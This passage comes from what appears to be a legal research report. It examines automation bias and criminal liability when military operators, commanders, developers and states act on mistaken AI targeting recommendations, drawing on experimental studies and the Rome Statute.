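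It is not clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The researchers suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task: they got 77% of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for knowledge of AI. But the two groups came from different countries and did the experiment three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

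The cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advice (6.5% of trials) as with human advice (6.1%). The adviser's reported record influenced them more. They changed 8.5% of answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when the adviser was described as still in training.

The civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 1,000 adults in each of the nine countries. Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had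 done well during practice. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI might make operators more trusting without making them much better at noticing errors. The experiment compared different people, though, and did not test the effect of taking a course.

### Advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They told participants to imagine directing drone strikes and reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or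 civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. These reversals made their answers much worse. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, compared with 53.8% of final answers when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

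People were more likely to change their minds to agree with the robot if they had been less sure of their first answer. They were also more likely to do so if they thought the robot was intelligent. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the robot's competence and were not simply deferring to authority. A motionless machine that displayed its opinion in a text box changed people's minds 65.1% of the time, and a humanlike robot had only slightly more influence.

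These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets'. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the cadets' 8.3% is a share of all trials with wrong advice, including those where the cadet had already made the same mistake. The cadets could also compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture they had barely seen. People may therefore defer most when they have nothing to check the advice against. The operator in variant A was in that position, but the operators in variants B and C had a second screen and a live feed.

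A newer military experiment is more relevant to variant F because it concerned moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. For 41 of them, the adviser was a robot. The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million lives) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million).

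The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the cadets changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human adviser, at 49% and 48%. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again, and 16 ended up with their original answer.

Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot adviser was as persuasive as the human one. In at most 8% of the explanations, cadets said they were just following the adviser. In most, they gave their own reasons, such as reducing the number of deaths or protecting the innocent. The experiment had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the explanations suggest a problem for courts, because an operator who sincerely describes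 a decision as their own may not realise how much the recommendation influenced it.

### Pilots and accountability

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated missions, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Almost a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid.

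The students thought the aid's instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling operators that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it. The aid also improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An army could reasonably adopt such a system even though it causes errors that people working alone would rarely make.

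In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who already felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots might be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

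Other studies of accountability had more encouraging results. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 study in which accountability improved performance.

Warning people about a system's specific weaknesses might work better than reminding them of their responsibility. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people did a hiring task with an AI system. Those warned about system errors clicked on detailed information 22 times on average, compared with about 15 times for those told they were responsible for the decision and 12 for a control group. The number of clicks varied so much within each group that these averages are only suggestive.

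Explaining the machine's advice does not always help. In a simulated steering task in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed 75.3% of correct recommendations and 56.6% of wrong ones, so they noticed some errors. A more transparent display made no significant difference.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often "remembered" cues that they expected but that had never appeared. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar error when they reported that the climbing airliner was descending. An operator might therefore testify in good faith to a check that, according to the system's logs, never happened.

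### What a simulation leaves out

No participant in these experiments was in danger or could kill anyone. None had worked a night shift or had a commander counting their approvals. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military targeting. Most participants were students, cadets at the start of their careers, or members of the public.

These differences could make the results either too high or too low. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, but a system in use would presumably be right more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels might therefore trust the next one more readily than the cadets did. On the other hand, operators may know the area and have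 colleagues to consult, and research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

Even a perfect estimate of how often operators defer to machines would not explain why a particular operator approved a particular strike. It could support the operator's claim to have missed a warning, but could not show that the operator was unable to notice it.

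### Trained obedience and learned trust

The law already makes some allowance for habits that armies create. The Leipzig court convicted Dithmar and Boldt of firing on the lifeboats but gave them lighter sentences because of their habit of obedience. Article 33 can excuse a soldier completely. A defender of the operator could argue that deference to a machine deserves similar treatment, because the army chose the software, wrote the procedures and set the two-minute limit.

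Research on design gives this argument some support. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems can weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. Devitt (2022) calls operators in such conditions "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whom the army has put in situations where they cannot make sound decisions.

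Devitt argues that people are morally to blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and control their own decision. Someone with bad information is not to blame unless their own actions kept them from being better informed. This would clear the operator in variant A, but it might not clear the operator in variant B, who failed to look at the second screen.

There are good reasons not to treat deference to a machine as a complete excuse. Armies want soldiers to obey, so a soldier who carries out an order is usually doing their job. But the army puts an operator between the recommendation and the strike to judge whether the recommendation is sound. An operator who accepts every recommendation is not doing that job and only delays the strike.

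The superior-orders defence also depends partly on coercion, but an operator who is free to reject a recommendation need not fear punishment for doing so.

Excusing operators because a machine influenced them could also reward inattention. Suppose one operator sees the children in variant C, hesitates, and then trusts the score, while another never looks at the live feed. The second operator was more completely under the machine's influence, so would have the better claim to an excuse despite having taken less care.

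A formula from Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, illustrates the problem. They measure a person's causal share in a decision as

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice and Y is the system's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's classification is known. The result is 0 if the person always does what the system recommends, and 1 if their choices have nothing to do with it.

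Suppose a system recommends striking half of the buildings it examines. An operator who always agrees scores 0. An operator who departs from the recommendation one time in ten, equally often for strike and no-strike recommendations, scores about 0.47. But an operator who ignores the system and decides by coin toss scores 1.

Douer and Meyer use this measure to show that a person with a major formal role may still contribute little when the system is much more capable. This is a useful warning that a human check may provide little protection. But the formula does not measure how careful the operator is. An operator could score 0 by checking every recommendation and finding it correct, or by never looking at any of them, so a low causal share cannot by itself be an excuse.

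The worry that an excuse would reward inattention is less convincing as an argument about deterrence than as one about fairness. If holding pilots accountable did not make them more careful, the threat of prosecution might not change operators' behaviour much either, and an excuse might not make them more careless. The fairness argument does not depend on deterrence, because an operator who skipped an easy check had a reasonable chance to prevent the deaths.

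Trust in machines may also differ less from trust in people than the proposed excuse implies. The cadets followed human analysts almost as often as they followed AI, and moral advice from robots was about as persuasive as moral advice from humans. An operator misled by an analyst's false report would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. It is hard to see why the same false report should excuse the operator completely because it came from software.

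A soldier usually knows that they are obeying an order, but a person affected by automation bias may not notice that there is anything to question. This difference favours the operator. However, the law of mistake already protects operators who honestly failed to notice, at least where the crime requires knowledge, so the remaining question is how much to blame them for carelessness.

If an army encouraged its operators to defer to a machine, that should count in judging their blame. The Patriot crew had learned in training to fire quickly and trust the system, so they were less to blame than a crew trained to check it would have been. When procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the bad results to decisions by senior officials, not to the operator's automation bias. A court could consider such training and procedures when deciding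 what a reasonable operator would have done, or reduce the sentence as the Leipzig judges did, without excusing every operator who deferred to a machine.

### The freedom to refuse

An operator may also refuse a strike the law would allow. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) treats this freedom as valuable in itself. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier can always spare someone. The paper's example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had an enemy soldier in view but did not shoot, partly because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran.

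Shany and Shereshevsky use this argument against autonomous weapons, even those that follow the law at least as well as people do. Once such a weapon is in use, nobody can decide at the last moment to let a target live, out of pity or on a whim. They argue that this damages the dignity of the attacker, who no longer makes a choice, and of the target, who can no longer hope for mercy. They accept that a weapon which greatly reduced suffering might still be justified.

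Shany and Shereshevsky do not apply the argument about autonomous weapons in the same way to systems that only make recommendations, because the operator can still say no. For them, the operator's formal ability to choose is what matters, even when the choice is made under pressure. They point out that soldiers also face strong pressure from comrades and superiors, and the law still holds them responsible. This counts against excusing deference. If the ability to refuse is what distinguishes a recommendation system from an autonomous weapon, the law should not treat the operator as unable to refuse.

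But a formal ability to refuse may make little difference in practice. Orwell could see the man he was about to shoot, while an operator may see only a yellow box and a score. In variant E, the standing order removes even that formal ability. The commander could have set a different threshold but never looked at this building, and the operator who looked at it had orders to approve the strike. Much of what Shany and Shereshevsky fear from autonomous weapons could therefore happen even when a human approves every strike.

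The operator was free to refuse the strike, and doing so could have saved the families even in variant A, where no check would have revealed that the label was wrong. They did not have to prove that the building was a shelter, and could have refused simply because they felt uneasy about bombing a crowded district based on a label and a number.

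## Who answers when the operator is excused

When the superior-orders defence excuses a soldier, a court can still punish whoever gave the order. If a machine misled the operator, there may be nobody comparable to punish. A court cannot imprison software, and the people behind it may have been as mistaken as the operator. A court is most likely to find someone to punish in variants D and E, because a commander gave an order in each.

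### Ordering a crime or committing it through someone else

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, people can be responsible for a crime they commit alone, jointly with others or through another person. They can also be responsible for ordering it, encouraging it or helping with it.

In one version of variant D, the operator thinks that killing forty displaced people for a few crates of rifles is clearly excessive, but trusts the commander's assurance that the law allows it. The superior-orders defence works as intended in this case. Even if Article 33 excuses the operator, the strike is still a war crime, and a commander who also thought the deaths clearly excessive is guilty of ordering it.

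The commander might know that the building is only a shelter and use the software's label to deceive the operator. The operator would then be honestly mistaken and lack the mental element, so arguably there would be no crime for the commander to order. Coco mentions that the criminal lawyer Kai Ambos would avoid this difficulty by treating ordering as a way of committing a crime through someone else. Prosecutors could also charge the commander directly with committing the crime through the operator, which Article 25 allows "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

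Some lawyers would treat a commander who commits a crime through software like one who commits it through an innocent person. Coco objects that software is not a person, and would treat the commander as committing the crime directly, like someone who pulls a trigger. The choice makes little practical difference, since the commander counts as a perpetrator either way.

But in variant D as first described, the commander believed the system's nomination. The honest mistake that clears the operator then clears the commander too, even though a superior gave an order. At the International Criminal Court, a human superior can be blamed for a false label only if they knew more than the operator.

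Whoever wrote the standing order in variant E never looked at this building, but may know much more than the operator about how often the system is wrong. If they know the error rate, they can be practically certain that some of the strikes will hit the wrong target, and prosecutors might treat that certainty as intent. However, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's essay on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), states that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. If so, a commander who wants to destroy weapons stores and merely accepts that some will turn out to be homes does not have the required intent to attack civilians.

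A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict this commander more easily. Coco gives the example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon destroys a school. Whoever wrote the standing order took a similar risk if they had seen the error figures and still told operators to approve everything above 0.9. Unlike the operators, they had more than two minutes to consider that risk. Coco adds that people can commit a crime by omission if they have a duty to stop a system, realise that it is causing unlawful harm and deliberately leave it running.

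Prosecutors might also argue that several people committed the crime jointly. They would have to prove that there was a common plan virtually certain to lead to the crime and that each person made an essential contribution. Coco imagines a data analyst hiding the weapon's false alarms and an engineer overriding its safeguards before the general authorises the strike. All three could be guilty if they acted together intentionally. The rule does not cover people who each did their job badly without a common plan.

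### Helping with a crime

Article 25 makes a person liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other tribunals have required only that the person knew they were assisting a crime and that the help had a substantial effect. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, while recognising that others could misuse it. The government later uses the flags to detain members of one group. The officer did not act in order to help with persecution, so Article 25's test would probably protect them, but they might still be liable under a test of knowledge.

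Under either test, someone must have committed the crime that the accused helped with. If the commander and the operator both honestly believed the label, the engineer who supplied the software contributed to a deadly mistake, but there was no crime to aid.

Scharf and Bazzy would rely on another part of Article 25, which covers people who contribute to a crime committed by a group acting with a common purpose. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted the militia leader Germain Katanga under it over an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. Katanga had provided weapons and support but had not carried out the killings. Scharf and Bazzy think systems such as Lavender can play a similar part in unlawful strikes, and call them "digital co-perpetrators". Programmers, procurement officers and commanders who knowingly contributed to such a system could then be guilty as accessories.

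Katanga's case is a weak precedent here. As Coco points out, the provision he was convicted under requires an identifiable group of people with a shared purpose. Contributors must also aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know that it intends to commit the crime. An army that is trying to bomb weapons stores has no criminal purpose, even if its software is unreliable. Scharf and Bazzy would sometimes extend liability to people who "should have known" what they were enabling, a standard close to negligence.

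The judgment also kept the Court's strict test of near-certainty for intent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) quotes the Court's statement that the person must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the consequence will not occur.

### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take necessary and reasonable measures. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The "should have known" test looks useful for AI cases because prosecutors would not have to prove that a commander knew about a system's errors.

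But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that the subordinate must have fulfilled every element of that crime, including the mental one. If the operator in variant D or E honestly believed that the building was a weapons store, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander would escape liability under Article 28 however carelessly they had supervised the operator.

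A superior can still be responsible when the operator has an excuse. Spadaro cites Chantal Meloni, who has written a book on command responsibility, for the view that a subordinate's justification also clears the superior but an excuse does not. An excused subordinate has still done something that the superior should have prevented or reported to the authorities. The superior is released only from the duty to punish, because the subordinate is not to blame.

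Oddly, the commander's liability under Article 28 in variant D therefore depends on why the operator is excused. If Article 33 excuses an operator who knew the facts, the commander may still be liable. But if the operator is acquitted because of an honest mistake about the building, the commander is not liable under Article 28 either.

According to Spadaro, the first time an autonomous weapon causes an unlawful attack, its operator may lack the mental element, in which case the commander is not liable either. After that, both are on notice, and the commander may have to withdraw the system until someone has corrected it. Other reasonable measures include training operators to recognise malfunctions, collecting reports on attacks, and limiting where and when the system may be used.

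Suppose the commander who wrote the standing order in variant E hears that an earlier strike hit a shelter, leaves the order in force and tells nobody. This is a serious failure of supervision, but the next operator does not know about the earlier error and may again make an honest mistake. Keeping operators uninformed could therefore help the commander avoid liability under Article 28. It would not help the commander against a charge of reckless attack, if a court accepted such a charge, because that charge depends on what the commander knew.

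### Is the software a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias, and later Scharf and Bazzy, propose treating the machine as the commander's subordinate to avoid the problem of the innocent operator.

Autonomous cyber weapons are programs that can select and attack targets in computer networks. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the relationship with a soldier, because the weapon and the soldier both make some decisions independently within a system of command. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The worm had to work without contacting its operators because the facility's network was cut off from the internet.

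Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that the subordinate's "crime" under Article 28 need only be the prohibited act, without the mental element. Commanders have to intervene before a crime is complete, and need not know exactly who is about to commit it, so they cannot be expected to wait until they know what the perpetrator intends. Buchan and Tsagourias add that commanders remain responsible if they fail to stop a subordinate whose mental impairment prevents them from forming the required intent. In their view, command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect of duty. Even if software could never be a subordinate, this reading would let a court convict a careless commander when a human operator had made an honest mistake.

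Scharf and Bazzy apply command responsibility to decision support systems, which they call "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to ensure that the software is properly designed, tested and updated. Commanders would also have to monitor it and intervene when it went wrong. Since nobody can usefully discipline software, any punishment would fall on the people behind it. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders.

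This reverses the comparison with superior orders. An operator who hoped for an excuse as the software's subordinate would instead count as its superior, and could be guilty because they should have known it was wrong.

Spadaro replies that control over a tool is different from control over a person. Judges have looked at whether a commander can give people orders, promote them, discipline them and start investigations. Commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict it to a certain area, but they can do that with any weapon, and it doesn't make the weapon a subordinate. They can't punish a machine or send it for trial, so they could never fulfil some of the duties in Article 28. Scharf and Bazzy suggest punishing the people behind the software instead, but that brings back the question of whether any of them committed a crime.

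Spadaro also rejects the comparison with a subordinate who has an excuse, because people have excuses in exceptional circumstances, while no machine can ever form the mental element of a crime. Looking only at the prohibited act is also a problem because the law of war tolerates some civilian deaths. Whether a strike was a crime depends largely on what the attacker was aiming at and expected to happen. Without those facts, it is hard to tell which deaths were crimes the commander should have prevented.

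The proposals fit recommendation software especially badly because the software does not attack anyone. Even if a program could be a subordinate and the prohibited act alone were enough, the operator or pilot, not the program, would have carried out that act.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt existing law because they doubt that states would agree on a new treaty and fear that negotiations could weaken the old ones. These are reasons to seek a solution in the courts, but they do not show that Article 28 already provides one. Spadaro describes the present law more accurately. Convicting a programmer as a negligent commander would be a large change, and Spadaro argues that extending the doctrine to superiors when no subordinate is guilty would conflict with the principle that nobody should be punished without fault.

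### Developers and the problem of many hands

Many people may have contributed to a false label. One team might have collected the training pictures and another labelled them, while a contractor wrote the software, an officer bought it, and a commander set the threshold. Coco calls the difficulty of identifying one responsible person the "problem of many hands". There is also a "problem of many things", because the output depends on data and processes that no single person fully knows or controls.

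The case against a contributor is clearest when they meant to cause harm. Coco describes a specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its targeting system mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy's soldiers then deploy the system without knowing about the corruption. The specialist intended the civilian deaths and could be guilty of attacking civilians, if corrupting the data counts as an "attack". If someone like this had caused the false label in variant A, a court might find them guilty even though everyone in the targeting cell had acted in good faith.

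A careless developer is much harder to convict. Spadaro explains that prosecutors would have to show that the developer's conduct fell under the law of war, was connected to an armed conflict and caused the crime. This could be difficult if the developer finished the work in peacetime, years before the strike. Coco adds that weapons manufacturers usually have no legal duty of care towards possible victims.

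Wood (2024) is less worried about the problem of many hands and argues that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a military system and for what follows. In variant E, that person is easy to find. But the commander may be responsible for the decision without being guilty of a war crime, because they may have lacked the required intent.

Bo thinks the number of people involved is only part of the difficulty. Programmers' choices shape what the software proposes, and its proposals shape what operators and commanders decide. Bo quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a mistaken strike can blame someone else. The person who prepared the target may feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may believe that the information was good. If they used a recommendation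 system, each could also blame the system.

### What the state owes

A state can be held responsible even when no individual is found guilty. The operator and the commander belong to the armed forces, and the state is responsible for what they do in that role. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI therefore raises no new problem in this area of law, although it exposes an existing one.

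Pacholska imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves. They approach a military base whose defence system flags them as a possible threat. They ignore lights and spoken warnings, and human sentries confirm that they seem hostile. The commander relies on the system's suggestion and orders an attack on them.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake like this breaks the rule of distinction. Some say it does, because the rule forbids attacks on civilians regardless of what the attacker believed. Others say "directing" an attack at civilians implies intent. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If that view is right, an honest mistake can sometimes protect the state as well as the operator.

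Compensation does not settle who is responsible, because states often pay victims without admitting liability. The United States did so after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and Pacholska notes that states do this even after obvious violations.

The duty to take precautions gives victims a better argument, because a breach can make the state responsible without being a crime. The operator may have breached that duty in variant B by not looking at the second screen, and the army may have breached it in variant A by setting the two-minute limit, if there was no military reason for it.

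State responsibility could therefore supply much of the accountability lost when an operator is acquitted, especially when the fault lies in planning. It can provide compensation and an official admission of wrongdoing. However, it does not punish the officers who set the time limit, and a state that denies liability may never have to defend the limit in court.

### Heller and Bo on mistakes nobody answers for

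The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts that AI creates a special problem when nobody is guilty. In a 2023 article, to which Bo's essay replies, he argued that the law already treats many mistaken killings by humans as accidents. A soldier does not commit a war crime by attacking a civilian vehicle while genuinely believing that it is an enemy tank, or when a normally reliable missile malfunctions without warning. Heller would worry about an accountability gap from autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the existing one for human soldiers. He thinks it could be smaller, because he expects machines to identify targets more accurately.

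Past mistaken strikes support Heller's description of the law. Nobody faced criminal charges over the strikes on Flight 655, the British Tornado, the Kunduz hospital or the Kabul car.

Bo agrees that this gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. The criminal law of war mainly addresses intended harm, and governments have shown little will to deal with unintended harm. Calling a strike a mistake can also conceal failures in how an army chooses its targets. Bo also objects to Heller's comparison, because people and AI systems increasingly select targets together and cause one another's errors. There are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and states have not agreed on how much error is acceptable.

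Heller's test also leaves open how to measure the gap. Suppose analysts working alone make 10 mistakes in 100 strikes, and analysts using software make 50 in 1,000. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many mistaken strikes, and perhaps nobody answers for them. An army that uses AI to attack more targets could pass Heller's test if he counts mistakes per strike, but fail it if he counts total mistakes.

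Heller's argument is strongest for the operator in variant A, who would also go free if a human analyst had given them the same false report. Bo's is stronger for the commander who wrote the standing order in variant E, because errors that a commander expects and accepts are not much like an unforeseen accident. Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and foreseeable risks, but this would require a broader mental element than Article 30 provides. Heller responded with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the final article in the exchange.

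### Blaming the nearest person

The wrong person may also answer for the system's failure. Bo cites research by Madeleine Clare Elish on aviation accidents. As automated systems took over more of the flying, people continued to hold the pilot responsible, even for the technology's shortcomings. Elish calls the pilot's role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo sees the same tendency in some accidents involving self-driving vehicles.

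An operator in a targeting cell could easily end up in this role. They approved the strike, but they did not choose the data, the threshold or the two-minute limit. Bo also mentions a "forced error", a real mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. An operator who missed a warning because superiors allowed 20 seconds per target might be an example.

Past military investigations do not show that armed forces usually make operators take the blame, and the penalties after Kunduz reached a general.

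Elish's concern is more serious where the law punishes carelessness, as military discipline does and a new offence for operators might. Investigators can use the system's log to see who accepted the recommendation and whether that person opened the second screen. But they may need planning documents that the army keeps secret to find out who decided that two minutes were enough, and what those people knew about the error rate.

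## Possible rules on reliance, tested on the same cases

Lawmakers could deal with operators who follow wrong recommendations in at least four ways. They could keep the existing law, create an excuse, create an offence, or make operators liable regardless of fault. As rules for a court, these might read as follows:

1. Ordinary mistake. Reliance on a recommendation is never an excuse in itself. If it gave the operator a false belief, the court applies the usual law on mistake.
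2. The reliance excuse. An operator who commits a crime by acting on a recommendation is not responsible if the armed forces had authorised them to rely on the system for that kind of decision, they did not know that the recommendation was wrong, and it was not manifestly wrong.
3. Careless reliance. An operator who acts on a wrong recommendation commits a separate, lesser offence if the strike was one that the law forbids on the true facts, and they knew of an unjustifiable risk of this (recklessness) or should have known of it (negligence).
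4. Strict liability. An operator who approves such a strike is guilty whatever they believed and however carefully they checked.

A recommendation is wrong here if it misdescribes the target or proposes an unlawful strike. It is manifestly wrong if an ordinary person with the same information would have recognised this at once.

The ordinary rule on mistake is the current law at the International Criminal Court. Scharf and Bazzy also treat reliance on faulty AI intelligence as a question of mistake, but they ask whether the mistake was reasonable, and Article 32 does not require a mistake to be reasonable.

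The reliance excuse is a hypothetical rule, written for this report to test the analogy with superior orders. It copies the structure of Article 33 but replaces the duty to obey with authority to rely on an AI system's recommendation. Nobody appears to have published such a rule. The closest work is Walker-Munro's article, which discusses an Australian War College scenario in which a pilot relies on sensor data and AI assessments that lead to an unlawful order to attack. Walker-Munro asks whether the pilot should have disobeyed, so the article concerns a human order based on a machine's output, as in variant D.

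The careless-reliance offence draws on two proposals. According to Coco, Jens David Ohlin has suggested an offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime" for crimes committed with autonomous weapons. Coco suggests that lawmakers also consider offences that require only negligence, or no mental element at all, and carry shorter sentences than intentional crimes. Coco's examples include an operator who must authorise the machine's choice of target, so the suggestion would be easy to apply to recommendation software.

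Scharf and Bazzy oppose strict liability and name Mia Swart, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake as its advocates. Swart's position may be less clear-cut, because Scharf and Bazzy also cite Swart's article for the objection that a rule based only on causation could produce unjust results when AI is involved.

The table shows the outcome for the operator under each rule, assuming the operator's account is true. The column on ordinary mistake applies the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge.

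| Variant | Ordinary mistake | Reliance excuse | Careless reliance | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing reveals the error | Not guilty | Excused | Not guilty | Guilty |
| B: the operator does not look at the date of the imagery | Not guilty | Excused, unless their authority to rely depended on checking the date | Reckless only if they suspected an error; probably negligent | Guilty |
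| C: children are visible on the live feed | Not guilty of attacking civilians if they believed the label; guilty of a disproportionate attack only if they judged the harm clearly excessive | Probably not excused | Reckless if the children made them doubt the strike; probably negligent | Guilty |
| D: a commander orders the strike | Not guilty | Excused if they relied on the system's nomination as well as the order | Not guilty | Guilty, unless the superior-orders defence still applies |
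| E: a standing order covers every score above 0.9 | Not guilty | Excused, unless the standing order was manifestly unlawful | Probably not guilty, unless they should have refused the standing order | Guilty, unless the superior-orders defence still applies |
| F: the system also reports that the harm is within the legal limit | Not guilty, because of the false label | Excused | Not guilty | Guilty |

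Only the careless-reliance offence is likely to lead to different outcomes for the operator who had nothing to check (A) and the one who skipped an easy check (B). In variant C, losing the excuse does not make the operator guilty, because the prosecution must still prove the mental element.

Article 33 can excuse the subordinate but leaves the superior liable. In Variant D, the reliance excuse could also protect the commander, who accepted the system's nomination before giving the order.

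Variant E shows how an army could excuse its own members by authorising them to rely on almost anything. To prevent this, a court would have to disregard an authorisation that plainly contradicted the duty to verify targets.

### What the excuse adds at the International Criminal Court

An operator who believed a false label, or only doubted it, already lacks the knowledge the Court requires to convict someone of intentionally attacking civilians. So when the error is purely factual, the reliance excuse doesn't protect anyone whom existing law would convict.

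Vallini explains why the source of a factual mistake should not matter. People who do not know what they are doing cannot respond to the rule against it, whether they misread the scene themselves or a superior misled them. The same reasoning applies if their mistake came from software.

The reliance excuse could make a difference when the operator knows the facts but is wrong about the law. In the earlier example, a system classifies a grocer as a lawful target because he sells food to fighters. An operator who knows this and accepts the classification has no defence under Article 32. The excuse might protect them if an ordinary soldier could have believed that supplying fighters made the grocer a lawful target. Article 33 might also protect them, but only if a superior had ordered the strike.

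The excuse is much narrower in cases about proportionality. The Court can convict only if the expected harm was clearly excessive and the operator judged it to be so. When both conditions are met, the recommendation will usually have been manifestly wrong as well. An operator who thinks forty deaths are clearly excessive for a few crates of rifles would probably lose the excuse, even if the software had classified the strike as within the legal limit.

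So the excuse would mainly protect people who accepted a system's mistaken categories of lawful targets. This is troubling because a software designer could add "supplier" to the list of targets, and every operator who accepted the category might then have an excuse even though no commander had ordered anything. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the excuse to factual errors, but it would then add nothing to the law the Court already applies.

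### Where carelessness is a crime

The excuse has more to do in national courts that punish negligence, because an honest mistake does not always defeat the charge there.

Italian lawyers already disagree about whether an order can excuse a careless mistake. Article 51 of the Italian Criminal Code holds a subordinate responsible for carrying out a criminal order unless a mistake of fact made them believe the order was lawful. *Blind Responsible or Tragic* (Spena, 2026) describes three readings of this exception. Some scholars think it only repeats the general law on mistake, so a careless subordinate could still be guilty of a negligent crime. Others would narrow it to exclude mistakes about rules outside criminal law, such as service regulations, because subordinates are supposed to know the rules they work under.

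Spena prefers a more lenient reading, under which even a careless mistake leads to acquittal. Unlike the code's general provisions on mistake, Article 51 does not expressly preserve liability for negligence. Spena thinks this difference makes sense because a superior's authority puts subordinates under psychological pressure. The narrower reading would also, oddly, let a superior rely on some mistakes that would not help the subordinate.

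The reliance excuse could give the operator in variant B similar protection. A court might otherwise convict them of negligent homicide for not looking at the second screen. The excuse would probably prevent that conviction, because the screen would have shown only that the imagery was old, which does not make the label manifestly wrong. But Spena justifies leniency by the pressure of a superior's authority, and an operator who is allowed to reject the recommendation is not under an order to accept it.

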